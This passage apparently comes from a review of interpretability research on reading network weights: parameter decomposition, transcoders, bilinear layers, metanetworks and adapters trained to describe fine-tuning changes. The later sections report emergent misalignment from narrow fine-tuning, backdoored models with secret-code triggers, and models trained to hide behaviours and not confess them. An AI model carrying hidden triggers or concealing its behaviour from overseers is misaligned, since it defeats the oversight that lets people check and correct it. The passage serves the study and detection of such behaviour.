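The loss of 2.72 shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The loss of 2.94 tests the claim about 205 pieces, and it corresponds to a perplexity about 26% higher than the original model's. The loss is lower when the other pieces are partly on, so they contribute something as a group.

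The adversary causes much greater damage. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence from the original is 0.83 nats, over 80 times the limit that Scherlis and Belrose set for a near neighbour. It rises to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A network that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8 nats, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

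Even so, many pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are active almost everywhere and together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had attended strongly to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect on it. This is good evidence that the mechanism spans several heads, so analysing each head separately would split it up. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and combines with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is".

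### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out which pieces produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set that preserved it. They did this once by simply switching off everything outside the set, and once with random and adversarial masks:

| Set of pieces | Probability of "her", rest off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
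|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces, found by switching off the rest | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and the others detect the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. Both pathways also appear among the 150, and removing one of the six from the original network changes its top prediction to "his". This explanation is correct but leaves out most of the computation. The six pieces predict "her" with more confidence than the whole network does, because switching off the rest also removes everything that raises the probability of other words.

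A second example shows the same thing using an ordinary ablation. After "< u , v", the network gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output pieces of the second attention layer from the original network cuts this to 0.015. In the set found with adversarial masks, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at about 1 when everything outside the set is off. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the result in the original network. This suggests one reason why searches find so many different circuits, since a small circuit can pass the lenient test without the parts it depends on in the full model.

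Even the 150-piece adversarial set gave "her" only 0.443 under attack, so it is still missing something. It is also too large to understand by inspection, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced only its strongest pathways.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is to train a transcoder, a wide layer that imitates an MLP layer while using only a few of its many units at a time. Because a transcoder has its own weights, it can reproduce the MLP layer's outputs by a different computation. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and compared the rise in loss with that of their own method. For the same number of active parts, their method raised the loss less under all three ways of counting parts.

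The pieces' lead over transcoders came partly from the training objective. Transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations, whereas the pieces are trained to match the network's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the lead disappeared. One set of these transcoders, with 16 active units per layer, raised the loss by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

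Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. When transcoders trained only on the original network's activations received the output of earlier transcoders instead, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained on the output of earlier transcoders failed when they received the original network's activations. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all conditions. This is a good argument for decomposing the weights themselves, since the transcoders had partly learned to correct one another's errors.

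The pieces are also less prone to feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder breaks a general feature into many narrow ones. The method always used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, even when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. This count is somewhat stricter than the one that gave 9,972. By contrast, the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to their size. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 2.7% for the pieces. The 2.7% figure is less persuasive evidence, because pieces from different runs seldom match closely at all.

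### An edit by hand

If a piece reads one direction and writes to another, replacing the direction it writes to should change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the vector $V$ and replaced $U$ with a vector that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the network would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

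Ordinary fine-tuning, using LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples, had smaller side effects than editing by hand for the same success rate, both near emoticons and across the whole data set. With only ten examples, LoRA's side effects were smaller near emoticons but larger across the whole data set. The examples were places where the decomposition had marked the piece as important, so LoRA also benefited from the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked this task because the network had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that one can predict the main effect of changing a piece, but it does not yet show that editing by hand is better than fine-tuning.

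### Whether another run finds the same pieces

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, repeated runs of the method should find that set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method five times with different random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

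| What they compared | Average best match between runs |
|---|---|
| Writing vectors $U$ | 0.48 |
| Reading vectors $V$ | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces $UV^\top$ | 0.28 |
| Groups of pieces, clustered into components | 0.32 |
| Whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but much less than ordinary transcoders do. The value for whole pieces is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors.

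Some of the disagreement could also be harmless. If the network always uses two pieces together, only their sum matters, and different runs can divide the sum differently. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces along any pair of perpendicular directions. Grouping such pieces into components should then make the runs agree. Grouping raised the value only from 0.28 to 0.32. However, Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned their grouping method, and it misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text.

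They suggest that there may be no single correct decomposition but a range of equally good ones, and they consider faithfulness to the computation more important than agreement between runs. Different runs can produce different pieces and still capture the same behaviour. The previous-token behaviour, for example, could well turn up in every run, because it also shows up in the network's attention.

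### What the decomposition depends on

The method defines importance on a particular set of texts, so it has the same limits as any definition of redundancy that depends on data. If the data in the two-weight example contained only $(1,1)$, the part $(2,-2)$ would not affect any output. The components would still have to add up to $(5,1)$, but nothing would determine how to divide $(2,-2)$ among them.

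The result also depends on how simplicity is measured and how strong the penalties are. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a computation is and use rank and frequency as stand-ins. Braun and colleagues note that using rank favours mechanisms within one layer, because the same computation spread over two layers may have a higher total rank. In the toy network with 100 functions, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method assigned several pieces to one function when the penalty on importance was too weak. When the penalty was too strong, the method broke up the output matrix and the reconstruction got worse. They could recognise the best setting because they had a good idea of what to expect, but nobody has such an idea for a language model.

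It is also unclear how much damage from an adversary is acceptable. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people intend to perform. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would remove the pieces that matter on biology texts, and those pieces are unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. This standard is reasonable for editing, but it offers less assurance to someone who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour, because the combinations that matter may be ones nobody thought to try.

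Scale is another obstacle. Even for this small transformer, the importance network's stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the transformer has. Nobody has interpreted the importance network, although the adversarial test provides a check on its predictions.

Finally, the effects of the pieces can't simply be added together, even though the pieces themselves add up to the weights, because their contributions pass through nonlinear neurons together. The graphs of pieces show how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them. In a rough first measurement, most pairs of pieces in the first MLP layer interacted little, while a few pieces interacted with almost all the others. Until researchers can describe these interactions, they can list the pieces a prediction needs but can't calculate the prediction from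 that list.

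## Whether behaviour can be read off the weights

Parameter decomposition runs a network on large amounts of text to find out which of its pieces matter. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried would prefer to work from the weights alone. Redundancy gives a sceptic an argument that this is impossible:

1. Many parameter vectors produce the same behaviour.
2. A quantity that differs among these vectors is not a fact about the behaviour.
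3. Individual weights differ among these vectors.
4. Nobody can therefore read the behaviour off individual weights.

The first premise is true, but each parameter vector still gives exactly one function. Someone who knows that $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ can multiply them and find that $f(x) = x$. At most, the argument shows that the information is spread over several weights, not that it is missing.

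The second premise depends on what counts as the same behaviour. If two weight vectors give the same output on every input, the difference between them cannot affect the output. But $(1,1)$ and $(101,-99)$ give the same output only when the two inputs are equal. The difference between them determines what happens on all other inputs, which is what someone reading the weights hopes to learn.

The third premise is true of some weights and false of others. A query weight can be set to almost any value without changing what the network computes, provided other weights are adjusted to compensate, but a weight between two tanh neurons cannot. According to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026), Fefferman and Markel proved in 1993 that the function of a tanh network determines its architecture and its weights, apart from the order and signs of the neurons. Barring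 special cases, the function therefore determines the size of such a weight. In attention, changes inside a head that preserve its function leave the query-key and value-output products the same, and François and Ravera propose using these products in place of the separate matrices.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim, but we still can't tell how much a weight matters from its size without knowing something about the inputs. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 100x_1 + x_2$ fixes both weights. If $x_1$ varies by 0.001 and $x_2$ by 10, the first term changes the output by 0.1 and the second by 10, so the larger weight matters less.

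### Layers that can be read without data

Some layers are much easier to read than others. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a gated MLP layer without its nonlinear function. The layer multiplies its input by two matrices and then multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

A third matrix maps $g(x)$ to the output. Language models with such layers perform almost as well as those with the usual gated layers.

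Each neuron computes $(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$, a sum of products of pairs of inputs. If neuron $a$ contributes to a chosen output with weight $c_a$, that output is

$$x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a c_a\,(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top).$$

Stacking the matrices $Q$ for all outputs gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, that describes the whole layer.

The tensor removes the layer's redundancy. For example, one neuron can compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ as $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$, or two neurons can compute the squares separately. Both versions have the same symmetric matrix $Q$. Quadratic forms that agree on every input always have the same symmetric matrix, so the function determines $Q$ completely.

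Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output becomes

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

The product $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and it equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. Each term depends on one direction in the input, and the terms don't interact.

When Pearce and colleagues kept only a few eigenvectors for each digit in a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about 0.01%. Two of the eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and two others respond to the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so the method gives fairly consistent results on this simple task.

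Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to find a flaw that ordinary testing could easily miss. In a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in less than 1% of the training images. Without having to run the network, they used these eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misclassify digits when added to the edge pixels alone.

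The eigenvectors still depend on a choice of coordinates. This classifier first maps the pixels through an embedding matrix, and one can change that matrix and compensate in the bilinear layer without changing the function. Such a change generally alters the eigenvectors unless it is a rotation. Combining the embedding matrix with $Q$ before computing the eigenvectors would avoid the problem.

Deeper networks are harder to interpret, because someone has to choose which outputs of a middle layer to explain. For small language models, Pearce and colleagues took these outputs from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. One output responded to negations such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words. The weights showed that it activates only when a negation occurs with a signal that would otherwise favour negative words, so it switches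 the prediction from negative words to positive ones. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues picked this example because it was clear. Training the autoencoders required data, so the method works without data only in shallow networks whose outputs already have a known meaning.

### Networks that take weights as input

Most existing models do not have bilinear layers. For these models, researchers can train a second network, called a metanetwork, that takes the weights of other networks as input. For example, a metanetwork might learn to predict accuracy by training on the weights and measured accuracies of many networks. These measurements supply the information about inputs that the weights lack.

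A metanetwork should give the same answer for functionally equivalent networks. If it has learned to rely on $a$ in $f(x) = abx$, it will treat $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ differently, although both compute $f(x) = x$. Designers prevent this by building in invariance, which here means that

$$F(ca,\, b/c) = F(a, b) \quad \text{for every } c \neq 0.$$

This rule covers all equivalent pairs except those with $ab = 0$. The pairs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ all give the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into another. Tran and colleagues accept such exceptions because they occupy a negligible part of parameter space.

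Some metanetworks output new weights, for instance to edit a network. Earlier designs usually required equivariance, meaning that a symmetry applied to the input weights must reappear unchanged in the output weights. Tran and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary, because the edited networks only need to compute the same function. Their looser condition, quasi-equivariance, allows a different symmetry to appear in the output. For example, the rules $(a,b) \to (2a, b)$ and $(a,b) \to (2ab, 1)$ both double the function, but the first satisfies both conditions and the second only the looser one. Dropping the strict condition improved results on several benchmarks and made the metanetworks only slightly larger.

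A metanetwork that respects symmetries gives consistent outputs for equivalent sets of weights, but those outputs may still be wrong. It is also limited to the kinds of tasks covered in its training, and its own weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's.

### Low-rank updates

Researchers often only need to know how a network has changed. When someone fine-tunes a public model and publishes the result, anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the neurons usually keep their positions and don't need to be matched between the two models first.

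LoRA, the fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA .$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank of the update.

The two factors are themselves redundant. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, the factors $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. A rank-16 update therefore has 256 redundant directions for each weight matrix it changes. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) defines metanetworks that give the same output for all these factor pairs. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, instead convert the update to a standard form before any network reads it:

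$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

This is the singular value decomposition. Each term reads from the direction $v_k$ and writes to the direction $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. The terms depend only on the product, apart from their signs and any ties between strengths. To save computation, Han and colleagues factor $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are perpendicular and have length 1. They then decompose only the $r \times r$ matrix $R_B R_A^\top$.

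Han and colleagues trained a transformer on these terms to predict facts about adapters without running them. One task was to identify the facial attributes in the celebrity photographs an adapter was trained on. The transformer scored 50 out of 100, compared with 16 for the best method that used the raw factors and 49 for an earlier design that respects the symmetry. It also predicted the accuracy of language adapters on science questions more precisely than the other methods, but it scored only 6 out of 100 at identifying emotions in training text. Removing the redundancy makes some information much easier to extract but does not guarantee that a reader can find everything.

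#### Small updates with broad effects

The size of an update is a poor measure of its effect. If $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ in $f(x) = abx$, adding 0.1 to $a$ changes the outputs by 1%, while adding 0.1 to $b$ doubles them.

Emergent misalignment is well documented in language models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

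In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and found that the share of misaligned answers had risen sharply. The update had low rank but was not necessarily small in length, because they used a scaling factor of 256.

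Rao and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from the adapter's weights when the behaviour changes. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's direction turns suddenly during training. In their own experiments, they saw one such turn while training on bad advice, but none when they switched to good advice and then back to bad. The behaviour also depended on superficial features of the data. A model trained on good advice at first seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but this resistance disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths.

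A small update can have such broad effects if it activates something the original model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a few directions in the original model's activations carry the misalignment. When the researchers removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. Adding the directions to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate to up to 45.4%. This suggests that interpreting an update requires looking at the model it changes.

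### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, make use of the original model by training it to report what fine-tuning has changed. They first fine-tune thousands of copies $M_i$ of a model, each with a known change. Then they train one additional LoRA adapter, $R$, that works with all the copies. For a question $q_i$ about the change and a correct answer $y_i$, they minimise

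$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus R}(y_i \mid q_i),$$

where $M_i \oplus R$ is the copy with the adapter attached. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on copies that it has never encountered.

In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only if the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and asked 100 others what topic they had been trained on, without giving the code. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In the second test, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that never appeared in them. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

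| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapters worked very well on the kind of change they were trained on. Having another model guess the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38. The topic adapter also handled a new kind of trigger, an invisible character in the message, scoring above 4.5. It still worked on higher-rank updates, though less well when fine-tuning had changed all of Qwen3-4B's weights.

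However, each adapter was useless on the other's task. Goel and colleagues blame the narrow training data. They also could not recover the triggers. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare the task to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone can see from the code that it may print "yes", but finding the right input can be practically impossible. A network can contain such a program. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers assume, then some behaviours cannot be found efficiently even with full access to the weights. The failed test is not an example of this, because anyone who knew the format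 could try all 1,000 three-digit codes.

Goel and colleagues leave open whether this method interprets weights or activations. The adapter influences what the changed model outputs as it runs, but it never receives the weight difference as a list of numbers.

### Tests on more realistic changes

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a model with 70 billion parameters and a much wider range of behaviours. It also added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. The main test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as covertly favouring a country, and not to confess them. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best competing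 tool that examines a model's internals.

The reports were often incomplete. For one model, which had learned to exploit the biases of a system that scores answers, reports with the adapter covered 16 of the 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. The reports also often described behaviours that a model did not have, especially when the adapter was attached to the original model. A report is therefore a useful lead for further testing but weak evidence by itself.

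The researchers in both studies had chosen the behaviours in advance. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested side effects that nobody had deliberately trained. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. For models and types of request that were both absent from training, their improved adapter averaged 41 out of 100 across several measures of accuracy, compared with 35 for the earlier design, 37 for a simple classifier that used the model's activations, and 34 for always giving the most common answer. The adapters therefore added little in this most realistic case.

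Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared reading weights with running them. They started with documents that instruct a model how to handle a type of task, such as reviewing code. Developers can convert such a document into a LoRA adapter, which keeps the behaviour but not the text. The researchers tried to recover the documents from 37 adapters. The table gives the share of the key instructions they recovered, both with the right adapter and with one made from a different document:

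| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Learned conversion of the weights into a prompt | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Running the adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Running the adapter, with keywords and similar instructions | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The learned conversion did no better with the right adapter than with the wrong one, so it had not extracted anything useful from the weights. But another network, given only the weights, picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 adapters. Identifying a document from a list requires far less information than writing out its contents.

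A network had generated all of these adapters directly from the documents' text. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers that followed a document. The methods that ran the adapter recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions from this second set, although these adapters gave about half the benefit of having the document in the prompt.

For such adapters, the researchers let an AI agent run the original and changed models side by side and write instructions based on the differences. In a household game, these instructions raised the original model's success rate from 25% to 58%. But instructions written with an unrelated adapter raised it to 52%, so the agent probably guessed much of what it wrote. To rule out guessing, the researchers trained adapters to follow arbitrary rules, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's instructions included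 the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never included an incorrect one.
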